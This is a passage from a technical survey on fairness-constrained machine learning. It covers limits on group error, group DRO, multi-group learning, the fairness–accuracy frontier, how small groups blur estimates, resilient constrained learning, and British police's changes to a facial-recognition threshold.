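| Smoothed version | 22.3% | 0.083 | 0.108 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.9% | 0.086 | 0.123 |

The smoothed version offered the best compromise. Its error rate was 1.4 points higher than that of ordinary training, a difference within the spread between runs. On new data, the reliability of the plain augmented Lagrangian's predictions varied more between groups, with a deviation of 0.221 compared with 0.061 for ordinary training.

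The switching method satisfied the loss constraint best, but it did worse than ordinary training on equality of selection rates and on equalised odds. Kliachkin and colleagues attribute this to settings that favoured the objective over the constraint, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the method met the constraint best. A mismatch between log loss and decisions is a more natural explanation.

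The Virginia experiment used five groups based on marital status. Ordinary training broke the bounds for widowed, divorced and never-married people. A fixed penalty met every bound in training but eventually broke the one for divorced people on test data. The constrained algorithms performed about as well as the penalty and needed less tuning, but none of them is guaranteed to converge for networks like these. The study does not report the worst group's error, so it can't show how much a limit on that error would raise overall error.

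### Networks that fit their training data perfectly

All of these algorithms act on training losses. A large network can classify every training example correctly, in which case every group's training error is zero and already meets any limit. MinimaxFairRelaxed then returns the network that ordinary training produces. Its errors on new people may still differ widely between groups.

Sagawa and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, to demonstrate the problem. In this form of minimax training, the algorithm uses exponentiated gradient after each batch to raise the weights of groups with high losses, then updates the network. Group DRO takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

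They used three tasks in which a misleading cue usually predicts the answer. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with water birds mostly on water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show water birds on land. The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. The MultiNLI task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are common in the contradictions. Each combination of answer and cue formed a group.

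| Task | Training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO | Overall accuracy, ordinary | Overall accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | To convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | To convergence | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| CelebA | Stopped early | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
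| MultiNLI | To convergence | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI | Stopped early | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Networks trained to convergence had at least 99% training accuracy on every group, so group DRO had almost nothing to reweight. On CelebA it did not change the worst group's test error, which was 58.9%. Sagawa and colleagues say group DRO brought no improvement in this setting, although it raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points.

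Stopping early prevents the network from fitting every training example, so fitting one group better can again mean fitting another worse. Ordinary training then favours the large groups, which is why stopping early made its worst-group accuracy even lower on both image tasks. Group DRO favours the worst group, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points. Strong regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, had a similar effect on the image tasks but did not help on MultiNLI.

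Richer networks are recommended because they shrink the duality gap, but with a fixed amount of data they also drive the training errors to zero. Every group then meets the error limit on the training data, so solving the constrained problem perfectly does not control the groups' errors on new data.

Even with regularisation, small groups had larger gaps between training and test accuracy. In Waterbirds the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_k to each group's loss, where n_k is the group's size and C is a constant chosen on validation data. In the constrained problem, the same correction would replace the limit γ with γ − C/√n_k, which is stricter for smaller groups. On Waterbirds, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered overall accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised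 worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points.

After similar tuning, sampling every group equally often came close to group DRO on the image tasks. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO, and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 88.9%. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached 64.8%, which was lower than ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

### What later experiments added

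Cherepanova and colleagues found that networks also overfit parity penalties. They changed the training loss of a face recognition network to separate women's faces more clearly. The accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new photographs of people in the training set. On people the network had never seen, the gap grew from 4.2 to 8.1 points, and accuracy fell for both sexes. Applying parity penalties to held-out data didn't help, because the network then overfit that data too.

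They also tried minimax training on the chest X-rays and concluded that it did not improve fairness, since the average gap between men and women on test data was 0.049, against 0.047 for ordinary training. The result looks better when judged by the worse-served group, women, whose average AUC rose from 0.781 to 0.840. Men's rose from 0.816 to 0.840. However, the test set had only 234 images. On the validation set of about 45,000 images, the lower of the two averages rose only from 0.753 to 0.758, so any real gain was probably small.

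As Sagawa and colleagues' results would suggest, the effect of a fairness penalty depends on network size. *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (2022) used CelebA to test a penalty that aims to equalise false-negative rates. The penalty cut the gap between groups from 48% to 37% in a very narrow network, but had almost no effect in networks large enough to fit the training data. The number of group labels also matters. *FRAPPE* (2023) applied the same penalty to the Adult income data with group labels on only 0.1% of the training records. The gap in false-positive rates vanished on the training data but kept growing on the test data.

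One remedy is to train the network normally and then retrain only its final layer under the fairness constraint, as *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes. With the earlier layers fixed, the final layer is a linear model, so minimizing log loss with a limit on each group's loss is again a convex problem. The limit will still have no effect if the final layer can fit its data perfectly, so the developer may need to retrain it on fresh examples.

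Another option is to use held-out data only to update the multipliers, so that the network never trains on it. But the multipliers work by reweighting the training data, and Sagawa and colleagues cite earlier evidence that reweighting has little effect on a network without regularisation.

Group DRO remains a standard starting point. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists strong regularisation and early stopping as its safeguards against overfitting, and notes that, unlike some newer methods, it needs a group label for every training and validation example. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues extended Group DRO to private training, which protects individuals' data by capping each person's influence on the network. This cap can cancel the extra weight that a group with high error needs. Their algorithm instead draws more examples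 from that group, and it achieved higher worst-group accuracy than earlier private methods without lowering overall accuracy.

*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) bounds how much replacing one training example can change the loss of a model trained with group DRO. The less the loss can change, the closer the model's loss on new people should be to its training loss. The bound is inversely proportional to both the strength of regularisation and the number of examples in the smallest group. If that group is half the size, the developer needs twice the regularisation for the same bound, however many examples the other groups have.

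## 2021–2026: What shapes the trade-off curve and how well data reveal it

The trade-off curve depends on the models a developer can choose from. Suppose the developer adds a fourth model to the three-model example, with errors of 0.12 on A and 0.22 on B. Its overall error is 0.130, the same as h1's, and its worst-group error equals γ_min. The curve becomes flat and the trade-off disappears, although the groups have not changed.

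A developer might find such a model by using a more flexible model type or adding an input. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, study the most flexible case, in which any rule can be used to turn a given set of inputs into a yes-or-no decision. The best achievable trade-offs then depend on the population and on how one values the outcomes, but not on the training method. A curve for one type of model can at best match these trade-offs, so it can't settle whether a decision maker could have reached the same goal with less inequality, a question that arises in discrimination cases. However, Wilms and Heitz allow a different cut-off for each group, so some of the rules behind their benchmark may be unlawful in lending.

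### Balanced and skewed inputs

In *Algorithm Design* (2023, first circulated in 2021), Liang, Lu and Mu study how the inputs shape the trade-off between two groups' errors. They plot the pair of group errors that results from each possible rule based on the inputs, including random rules. Their *fairness–accuracy frontier*, which Fallah and colleagues later adopted, contains every pair that no other pair improves on, judged by the two errors and the gap between them.

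The shape of the frontier depends on the rule with the lowest error on group A and the rule with the lowest error on group B. The inputs are *group-balanced* if each group has lower error than the other under its own best rule. They are *skewed* towards A if A has lower error than B under A's best rule and no higher error than B under B's best rule.

Skew can arise when the inputs are more informative about one group, perhaps because a hospital keeps better records on its richer patients. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a score of 0 or 1 correctly predicts the outcome for 3/4 of one group and 2/3 of the other. Following the score minimizes both groups' errors, at 0.25 and 0.33. The only way to narrow the gap is to follow the score less often, which raises both errors until they meet at 0.50, where decisions are random. Every pair of errors along the way is on the frontier, because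 each increase in error narrows the gap.

In the published version, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude that raising both groups' errors to narrow the gap is justified if and only if the inputs are skewed. Even then, it is justified only for someone who values a smaller gap for its own sake, and a limit on group error never requires raising both errors. In the score example, following the score minimizes both overall error and the worst group's error, so the trade-off curve is flat.

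Group balance also determines what sets the tightest limit, γ_min. If the inputs are skewed towards A, B's error is at least as high as A's even under the rule that is best for B, so γ_min is the lowest error that any rule can give B. This is when the trade-off curve can be vertical at γ_min. With balanced inputs, γ_min occurs where the two groups' errors are equal, and the curve usually has a finite slope there.

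### What leaving out group identity does

If the inputs reveal each person's group, a single rule can give both groups their lowest errors at once, so the trade-off curve is flat.

A developer who knows each person's group can give both groups their lowest errors at once. Without group identity, the developer can still give either group its lowest error by applying that group's best rule to everyone, but may not be able to do so for both groups together. The effect of leaving group identity out therefore depends on balance.

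Skewed inputs don't change γ_min, but meeting it can raise overall error more. The three-model example is skewed towards A, because A and B tie at 0.22 under B's best model. A rule that knew each person's group could use h1 for A and h3 for B, with errors of 0.10 and 0.22 and an overall error of 0.112. Without group identity, meeting the same limit of 0.22 gives an overall error of 0.220.

With balanced inputs, leaving out group identity raises γ_min itself. Liang and colleagues suggest that frequent changes of address could be a good sign for high-income borrowers, who move for new opportunities, and a bad sign for low-income borrowers, who move because of evictions. Suppose that half of each group moves often, and that the groups repay at these (invented) rates:

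| Group | Frequent movers who repay | Others who repay |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 80% | 20% |
| Low income | 30% | 70% |

A lender who knows only how often people move can approve frequent movers, with errors of 0.20 on the high-income group and 0.70 on the low-income group. Approving everyone else gives errors of 0.80 and 0.30. No rule based only on this information, or mixture of such rules, brings the worst-group error below 0.50. A lender who also knew each applicant's group could reach errors of 0.20 and 0.30.

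Liang and colleagues also study a regulator who controls the inputs while a lender, who cares only about accuracy, chooses the rule. The regulator can ban an input, blur it or add noise to it. They assume that the lender would rather use either group's best rule than have no information. Banning group identity is then a mistake for every regulator who values accuracy and equality, however they weigh the two, exactly when each group does strictly better than the other under its own best rule. The regulator could do better by releasing some combination of group identity and the other inputs. Simply giving the lender everyone's group label would not necessarily help, since the lender might use it in a way the regulator dislikes.

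### Multi-group learning

Researchers studying *multi-group learning* question whether the groups need to compromise at all. They seek a single predictor that does nearly as well on each group as that group's best model in a class the developer chooses, even when the best models differ and the groups overlap. The predictor can be more complex than any model in that class.

Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, states the goal as follows, with q_g for group g's share of the population and τ for the tolerance. The predictor Q must satisfy

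q_g × (ε_g(Q) − ε_g(h)) ≤ τ for every group g and every model h in the class.

A decision list is a simple way to achieve this. The developer starts with any model and looks for a group on which some other model would break the inequality. If one exists, the developer adds a rule to the top of the list, such as "for members of group B, use h3". Each new rule lowers overall error by more than τ, because it improves predictions for that group and leaves everyone else's unchanged. Overall error can't fall below zero, so with τ = 0.01 the list needs fewer than 100 additions.

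In the three-model example, the developer starts from h1. Switching B to h3 lowers B's error by 0.18. Multiplied by B's share of 0.1, this is 0.018, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.01, so the developer adds the rule. The resulting errors are 0.10 and 0.22, and the overall error of 0.112 is lower than at any point on the original trade-off curve.

The same procedure handles overlapping groups. A new rule for people over 60 may make predictions worse for women, because it also applies to older women. If predictions worsen enough, the developer will find that the inequality no longer holds for women and will add another rule.

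### How much data multi-group learning needs

Decision lists are simple but need a lot of data. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2022 method that needs less data and uses "sleeping experts". Each expert pairs one model with one group and is awake only for members of that group. The algorithm processes the training records one at a time, shifting weight towards the awake experts with the lowest losses. To predict for a new person, it draws a model using these weights, averaged over all steps, counting only the experts awake for that person.

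With n training records, the predictor's error on group g exceeds that of the group's best model by at most an amount of order

√(ln(number of models × number of groups) / (n q_g)).

The number of groups has little effect on the bound because it appears inside a logarithm. With 1,000 models, going from 10 groups to 1,000 raises the bound by only about 22%. The size of the group matters much more, since the bound depends on n q_g, the expected number of its members in the data. Sun and colleagues show that training a separate model for every combination of groups, though simpler, performs poorly when there are many groups.

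A group's excess error can shrink in proportion to 1/(n q_g) instead of its square root if the group is easy enough to learn. This happens, for example, when the class contains the best possible classifier for the group and no group member's outcome is close to a coin toss. The same predictor achieves the faster rate for every group that meets the condition, so the developer doesn't have to know in advance which groups do.

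Sleeping experts become impractical when the class of models is very large or infinite, because the algorithm must keep a weight for every pair. Okoroafor's algorithm avoids this by calling a weighted learner that searches over groups and models together. The number of records it needs is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

(d_G + d_H)/τ²,

where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the groups and the models. Okoroafor also proves that, under mild conditions on the groups and models, no algorithm can do substantially better, however much computation it uses. Earlier methods that relied on a learner of this kind needed about 1/τ³.

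Small groups need more records because the tolerance τ limits a group's excess error multiplied by its share of the population. To guarantee an excess of at most 0.05 on a group with a 10% share, τ must be 0.005, which makes 1/τ² equal to 40,000. The number of records needed is 40,000 multiplied by the VC dimensions and the logarithmic factors. A second algorithm replaces 40,000 with 1/(0.1 × 0.05²) = 4,000 and needs only an ordinary weighted learner for the models. It applies when nobody belongs to more than a fixed number of groups and the developer can list each person's groups. If groups are defined by any combination of race, sex and age, for example, each person belongs to eight, counting the whole population as one.

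Bergam, Deng and Hsu (2026), in *The price of multi-group transductive learning*, studied how much serving many groups adds to the error on one of them. They assumed that for each group, some model makes no errors. If training and test cases are drawn at random from the same population, serving all the groups multiplies the error bound by at most a power of the logarithm of the sample size, however many groups there are. If instead the cases are a fixed list and the learner must predict one of them from the labels of all the others, then with 11 overlapping groups, some group's error can be at least five times what it would be if the learner served that group alone.

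### Why a trade-off can remain

Multi-group learning removes the compromise caused by requiring a single model from a limited class, but not the compromise caused by missing information. The theory defines groups as sets of inputs, so the predictor can always tell which groups a person belongs to. In the address example, the lender sees only how often people move, so it cannot distinguish high-income movers from low-income movers, even though they repay at very different rates. The worst-group error of 0.50 is the lowest that any rule based on that input can achieve, so a more complex predictor would not help.

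Some developers also need one simple model. A decision list that uses h1 for A and h3 for B is close to having separate models for the two groups, which may be unlawful in lending. Okoroafor's randomised predictor is even harder to explain to an applicant. It averages as many simpler predictors as there are training records, and each of those contains the same number of group–model pairs, so 10,000 records produce 100 million pairs.

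Even when neither obstacle applies, a model that matches each group's best model may still exceed the limit. If the best model for group B has an error of 0.22, a guarantee of matching it gives a developer no reason to expect to meet a limit of 0.20.

### How small groups blur the curve

So far, the trade-off curve has described either a whole population or a particular set of training data. A developer has only a sample of the population, and group errors in the sample differ from those in the population.

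Diana and colleagues bound this difference separately for each group. Let n_k be the number of people from group k in the sample, ε_k(h) the group error in the sample and ε′_k(h) the true group error. For a class of classifiers with VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|ε_k(h) − ε′_k(h)| ≤ C √((ln(1/δ) + d ln n_k)/n_k),

where C is a constant that they do not specify. The bound holds for every model in the class at once, so it covers whichever models the algorithm picks, and mixtures of them too. For the worst-group error, one takes the largest of these bounds over the K groups, with K/δ in place of 1/δ. The bound shrinks as n_k grows, so the smallest group determines the result. Collecting more data on the majority doesn't improve it.

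The table shows how much group size matters. The second row leaves out C and uses δ = 0.05 and d = 10, the VC dimension of a linear classifier with nine features. The third row is the standard error when a developer tests a single model, with a true error of 0.24, on new members of the group.

| | 100 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Leading term, 1/√n_k | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Square root in the bound | 0.70 | 0.10 |
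| Standard error for one tested model | 0.043 | 0.004 |

The bound is too loose to use for a group of 100, but its leading term alone is five times the relaxation from 0.22 to 0.24 in the three-model example.

Errors in measuring group errors shift the estimated curve sideways. Suppose every group's error in the sample is within u of its true value. A model that meets a limit of γ in the sample may have true group errors as high as γ + u, while a model that truly meets the limit may appear to break it. The sample's curve at γ can therefore be anywhere between V(γ + u) and V(γ − u), apart from any error in measuring overall error.

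With u = 0.01 and a limit of 0.24, that range is 0.132 to 0.176, a width of about 0.044, which is u times the multiplier of 4.4 on the steep stretch. So the data are least informative where the curve is steepest, which is also where loosening the limit is most worthwhile. With u = 0.10, every model might appear to exceed the limit on the sample, because the true curve does not extend down to 0.14.

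A developer can estimate the difference between the errors of h2 and h3 more precisely by testing both models on the same new people, because their shared mistakes cancel out. Suppose that exactly one of the models is right for 10% of group B. The standard error of the difference is then √((0.10 − 0.02²)/n_B), which is 0.032 for 100 people and 0.003 for 10,000. The true difference of 0.02 would be hard to detect with 100 people and easy to detect with 10,000.

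The gain to group A is easier to detect because A's error falls by 0.10 and A has nine times as many members. A modest sample can therefore show clearly that a looser limit helps the majority, while leaving the size of the harm to the minority uncertain.

### Estimation error falls unevenly on the groups

Fallah and colleagues studied what happens to each group when a developer chooses the right weights but trains on limited data. Their main results are for linear regression with two groups, squared loss and a single shared model.

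If the fitted model differs slightly from the intended one, the weighted average of the two groups' errors barely changes, because the intended model minimizes that average. Each group's own error usually changes more, because the intended model usually doesn't minimize it. In the earlier one-parameter example, ε_A = θ² and ε_B = 1 + (θ − 1)². A limit of 1.25 gives the groups equal total weights, and the best choice is θ = 0.5. If the developer's estimate is 0.45 instead, the weighted average rises only from 0.75 to 0.7525, but group B's error rises from 1.25 to 1.3025, which exceeds the limit.

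| | θ = 0.50 | θ = 0.45 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on A | 0.2500 | 0.2025 | −0.0475 |
| Error on B | 1.2500 | 1.3025 | +0.0525 |
| Equally weighted average | 0.7500 | 0.7525 | +0.0025 |

The average rises by only 0.0025, but B's error exceeds the limit by 21 times that amount. A developer who monitored only the average would miss the change.

Fallah and colleagues prove that when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally spread out within each group, and there is enough data, each group has a nearly even chance of ending up with a lower error than intended. The two groups can't both gain from the same estimate, because the weighted average of their errors can't fall below its minimum.

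Estimation error can cause unequal average harm even when groups are the same size. The groups share a model, so they share its estimation error, but the same mistake in a coefficient increases error more for a group whose inputs vary more. In simulations with 15 features and 30 people per group, the group whose inputs were 2.5 times as spread out had the larger average increase in error. When the inputs were equally spread out but the groups had 50 and 30 people, the increases were roughly equal.

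The groups' differences also matter if the developer must use the same small sample to estimate how the inputs vary. The best shared model depends on both that variation and each group's own best coefficients, so errors in estimating the variation add a bias that grows with the square of the distance between the two sets of coefficients. A lender with many application forms can avoid this bias, even if it knows repayment outcomes for only a few applicants.

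### How to divide a sampling budget

The same theory suggests how many people to sample from each group. Let w_k be group k's weight in training, σ_k the standard deviation of the noise in its outcomes and ρ_k the spread of its inputs. If the developer already knows how the inputs vary, and they are uncorrelated and equally spread out within each group, the rule is

n_A/n_B = (w_A σ_A ρ_A)/(w_B σ_B ρ_B).

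The developer should collect more data on a group that has more weight, noisier outcomes or more varied inputs. In one simulation, the formula gave 73% as the best share of the sample to take from one group, and the actual best share was about 71%.

A developer with a limit on group error can weight each group by its population share plus its multiplier. If A is 90% of the population with a multiplier of zero, and B has a multiplier of 3.5, the weights are 0.9 for A and 0.1 + 3.5 = 3.6 for B. If the groups have equal noise and spread, the developer should sample four people from B for every person from A. This would require a small pilot sample, because the multiplier is unknown before training.

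Oversampling B in this way only makes the estimate of B's error in the objective more accurate. It does not give B's errors extra weight, because each group error is an average over that group's members.

If the developer must also learn how the inputs vary, the bias is smallest with equal numbers from each group. The more the groups' best models differ, the more this bias dominates, and the closer the best division is to half and half. Fallah and colleagues saw this shift in their simulations. Their rules assume every record costs the same to collect, which may not be true for a hard-to-reach group.

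They also bound the error along the whole frontier. With high probability, for every choice of weights at once, the fitted model's true pair of group errors is within a distance of

C_U Σ_k [√((d + ln(8/δ))/n_k) + (d + ln(8/δ))/n_k]

of the intended pair, where d is now the number of features and C_U is a constant that depends on the groups but not on the sample sizes. Because the bound covers all the weights, a developer can look at many fitted models before choosing one and still rely on it. With 10 features and δ = 0.05, each group adds about 0.54 to the sum if it has 100 people and 0.04 if it has 10,000. The smaller group again sets the precision.

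### Testing hypotheses about the frontier

*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) develops statistical tests for Liang and colleagues' frontier. For each combination of inputs, Liu and Molinari estimate the average loss that a "yes" and a "no" would cause in each group. For any pair of group weights, the best rule gives each person the answer with the lower weighted loss. Averaging these lower losses over the sample gives the lowest achievable weighted error. Because the set of achievable error pairs is convex, repeating this for every pair of weights traces its whole boundary.

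Liu and Molinari prove that the estimation error for all the weights together shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and is approximately normal in large samples. The same estimates could be used to estimate the trade-off curve, because the lowest weighted errors determine V(γ) by strong duality.

One test bears on whether to ban group identity as an input. Its null hypothesis is that the inputs are skewed or only just balanced. If the test rejects this, each group does strictly better than the other under its own best rule, and Liang and colleagues' result counts against a ban. Failure to reject is not evidence of skew, because the sample may be too small.

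Another test checks whether a company's existing rule has a *less discriminatory alternative*, meaning a rule with no higher error for either group and a smaller gap between them. The pairs of group errors that would improve on the existing rule form a convex region next to that rule's own pair. If a straight line can separate this region from the achievable pairs, the existing rule is already on the frontier. If the data reject the hypothesis that such a line exists, a better rule exists. Someone challenging a hiring algorithm in court could use this result, but because the test considers every possible rule, the company might object that the better one is too complex to use.

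The tests require inputs that vary smoothly. For inputs that don't, such as the number of past defaults, Liu and Molinari suggest adding a little random noise. The tests also assume that the sample records everyone's outcome, but a lender observes repayment only for the people it approves. According to Fallah and colleagues, a 2026 follow-up by Liu, Molinari and Velez extends inference about the frontier to selectively observed outcomes.

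## 2021–2026: Choosing the limit and the units it is stated in

Training can find the best model within any feasible limit γ, but someone has to choose γ. A developer can take it from an outside standard, from the shape of the trade-off curve or from a stated weight on each extra mistake. The units also matter, because a limit on raw error can protect different people than a limit on error relative to what was achievable.

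### Taking the limit from an outside standard

A regulator, a contract or a clinical guideline might set the highest error rate allowed for any group. The developer then can't adjust the limit to suit the model. This approach fits sufficientarianism, which requires every group to reach a minimum level and is one of the theories of justice that Wilms and Heitz consider.

However, an outside standard does not depend on the trade-off curve. In the three-model example, no model meets a standard of 0.20, and a standard of 0.40 has no effect. Loosening the standard from 0.225 to 0.24 would lower the overall error from 0.198 to 0.132, but someone who had not seen the curve would have no reason to prefer 0.24.

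Often there is no standard limit to adopt. In February 2026, a Home Office minister told Parliament that the department had not set an acceptable proportion of misidentifications for live facial recognition, in which police compare passing faces with a watchlist. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, includes the minister's answer on its page *Police* (2026).

Without a standard, researchers tend to start from their models' existing performance. In *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Hounie, Porras-Valenzuela and Ribeiro (2024) minimised average loss while limiting the loss at each forecasting step, which is the constrained problem with those steps as the groups. They based the limit on the performance of an unconstrained model, tried six values and reported results for the best. This is a practical way to get a feasible limit,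 but it doesn't establish how much error people should have to tolerate.

### Stopping where the curve flattens

A developer can instead loosen the limit until loosening it further would barely reduce overall error. In the three-model example, this rule gives a limit of 0.24, where the multiplier drops from 4.4 to 0.0125.

A smooth curve has no such corner. In the one-parameter example, where every person gets the same prediction θ, the multiplier falls gradually from 8 at a limit of 1.01 to 0.8 at 1.25. A developer who loosens the limit until another unit of slack lowers overall error by less than 2 units stops at 1.09, while one who uses a threshold of 1 unit stops at 1.20. The shape of the curve is no reason to prefer either threshold, and stretching one axis of the plot can make the bend appear to move.

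### Stating a price

Both developers are really choosing a price, and it is easier to debate a price in terms of people. Suppose that a developer counts one mistake in group B as equal to w mistakes in group A. If only B's error is at the limit, the matching multiplier is

λ_B = (w − 1) × p_B,

where p_B is B's share of the population. With w = 5 and p_B = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.4.

In the three-model example, every w between 1.125 and 45 selects h2, so people who disagree widely about w could still agree on the model. In the one-parameter example, the disagreement matters because the same two values of w give limits of about 1.79 and 1.03.

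Fixing the relative weight of mistakes in the two groups also does not guarantee that group B's error will stay low. If B turns out to be hard to predict, its error can rise a long way while the weight stays the same.

### Resilient constrained learning

Hounie and colleagues combine a limit with a price that rises as the developer departs from it. The developer starts with a nominal limit γ, and each group k gets its own slack, u_k. Hounie and colleagues write the cost of slack as h(u), but since h already denotes a model, c(u) is clearer. The problem becomes

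minimise ε(h) + c(u) subject to ε_k(h) ≤ γ + u_k for every group k, with every u_k ≥ 0.

The cost is zero when there is no slack, and it is convex, so each further unit of slack costs at least as much as the last. Meanwhile, each further unit lowers overall error by less. The best amount of slack is where the two rates meet:

marginal cost of slack for group k = λ_k.

If the multiplier were higher than the marginal cost, loosening the limit slightly would reduce overall error by enough to outweigh that cost. If the multiplier were lower, the developer should tighten the limit.

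In the one-parameter example with a nominal limit of 1, the tightest feasible one, and a penalty of 400u² on slack u, only group B needs slack. The multiplier at slack u is 0.9/√u − 1, and the derivative of the penalty is 800u.

| Slack u | Multiplier | Marginal cost | Overall error | Cost of slack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 11.7 | 4 | 0.878 | 0.010 | 0.888 |
| 0.010 | 8.0 | 8 | 0.830 | 0.040 | 0.870 |
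| 0.020 | 5.4 | 16 | 0.765 | 0.160 | 0.925 |

The rates meet at u = 0.01, so the method loosens the limit to 1.01 and accepts an overall error of 0.83.

The algorithm finds the slack during training by repeating three updates:

1. Train the model for some steps on the weighted loss, with the current multipliers as extra weights.
2. Raise each group's slack if its multiplier is above the marginal cost, and lower it if the multiplier is below.
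3. Raise each group's multiplier if its error is above γ + u_k, and lower it otherwise.

Neither the slack nor the multipliers can fall below zero.

The method works even when the nominal limit is infeasible. With a nominal limit of 0.95 and the same cost, it settles at a limit of about 1.0005, just above the minimax value. With that nominal limit, the multipliers in MinimaxFairRelaxed would grow without end.

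The relaxation also gives a more useful guarantee for neural networks. The earlier bound on the duality gap relies on a slightly tighter limit than the one chosen, so it fails at the minimax value, where no tighter limit is feasible. Hounie and colleagues' bound depends instead on the penalty for slightly more slack. In this example, if the network's limited flexibility changes a loss by at most 0.01, the bound is 0.17 before sampling error.

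### The choice of limit returns as the choice of cost

The coefficient of 400 was arbitrary. With a cost of 43.75u², the marginal cost at u = 0.04 is 3.5, which equals the multiplier at that slack, so the method selects a limit of 1.04 instead of 1.01. In general, a cost of αu² gives a slack of u when α = λ/(2u), where λ is the multiplier at that slack. A developer can therefore obtain any limit between γ_min and γ_max by choosing the coefficient.

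The choice of coefficient matters less when the curve has a sharp corner. In the three-model example with a nominal limit of 0.22, any coefficient from about 0.31 to 110 selects h2. With a coefficient of 400, the limit stops before reaching h2, at 0.2255, where the overall error is 0.196.

Choosing the form of the penalty on slack also requires judgement. A linear penalty grows by the same amount with each unit of slack. A quadratic penalty adds almost nothing for the first bit of slack, so the method loosens every limit that raises overall error at all. A developer who must treat γ as a strict maximum therefore shouldn't use a quadratic penalty with γ as the nominal limit.

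With a quadratic penalty on slack, each group's slack is λ_k/(2α), so the most slack goes to the groups with the largest multipliers, whose limits raise overall error the most. This is efficient, but it may give the weakest protection to people for whom the model already performs badly. A developer can prevent this by requiring the same slack for every group, but this loosens limits that the model could have met for some groups.

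### Experiments with learned slack

Hounie and colleagues saw this pattern in their federated learning experiments. Clients with more examples from rare classes received more slack, and raising α reduced the slack towards zero.

In the earlier figures, learned slack helped most clients slightly but hurt a few badly. However, the strict constraint had larger violations on test data for some outlying clients, so a tighter limit in training did not always protect them better.

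Another experiment used versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which the researchers had rotated, shifted or rescaled the images. They limited the loss under several kinds of transformation, including some that were irrelevant to the data. The method loosened the limits for the irrelevant transformations more than the other limits.

| Training | Accuracy, rotated by up to 180° | Accuracy, shifted | Accuracy, original |
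|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 94.49% | 94.64% | 98.45% |
| Strict limits | 94.55% | 93.74% | 98.74% |
| Resilient limits | 95.38% | 95.21% | 98.86% |

On shifted digits, strict limits made the model less accurate than no limits, while learned slack made it more accurate. This supports using slack when the developer may have chosen some limits badly. It doesn't show how to treat a limit that protects a group of people, since an irrelevant rotation of a digit doesn't need protection.

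Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, applied learned slack to language models. They fine-tuned small models with a constraint on every example instead of every group. In one task, the probability of refusal had to be high enough for each harmful request and low enough for each harmless one. Each example had its own slack, with a quadratic penalty. The method reduced the most serious violations while largely preserving performance. They still had to tune the penalty's coefficient because they did not know in advance how much relaxation was appropriate.

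### When British police loosened a limit

British police faced a similar choice over the face-recognition system that searches custody photographs. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for images of women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the similarity threshold for a potential match, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

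Wilding and Boffey reported these events for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian in December 2025, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using the council's documents. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%.

The Home Office stated, in an answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police*, that a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness between groups against "the operational imperative to find true matches".

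The fall from 56% to 14% is a poor measure of how many correct matches were lost at the higher threshold, because it counts false matches as successes. The National Physical Laboratory measured correct and false matches separately. At a threshold of 0.9, which eliminated false matches in its tests, 91.9% of searches for people in the database still found the right person. The Home Office said the figure was over 99% at the setting police used. The laboratory used mostly good photographs, so the loss in real investigations may have been larger. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council would not tell the reporters which threshold was in use.

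The stricter threshold of 0.9 eliminated false matches for every group, but the system missed correct matches more often for Black subjects than for the others. It found the right person for 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of White subjects and 87% of Black subjects.

This case resembles loosening γ, since police accepted more errors for some groups in return for more leads overall. But police did this by moving one threshold, which changed false matches and missed matches for every group. Nobody retrained the system or gave any group extra weight. Police also published no maximum false-match rate for any group, so outsiders could not check whether a limit had been met.

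In ordinary prediction, a mistake affects the person whose data the model receives, but a false match in these searches mainly affects someone else whose photograph is in the database. Officers review each match before acting, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the searches. Nobody knows how many people police have questioned because of a false match. According to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, the government asked inspectors to examine whether the bias had affected anyone, and the inspection was due to begin by the end of March 2026.

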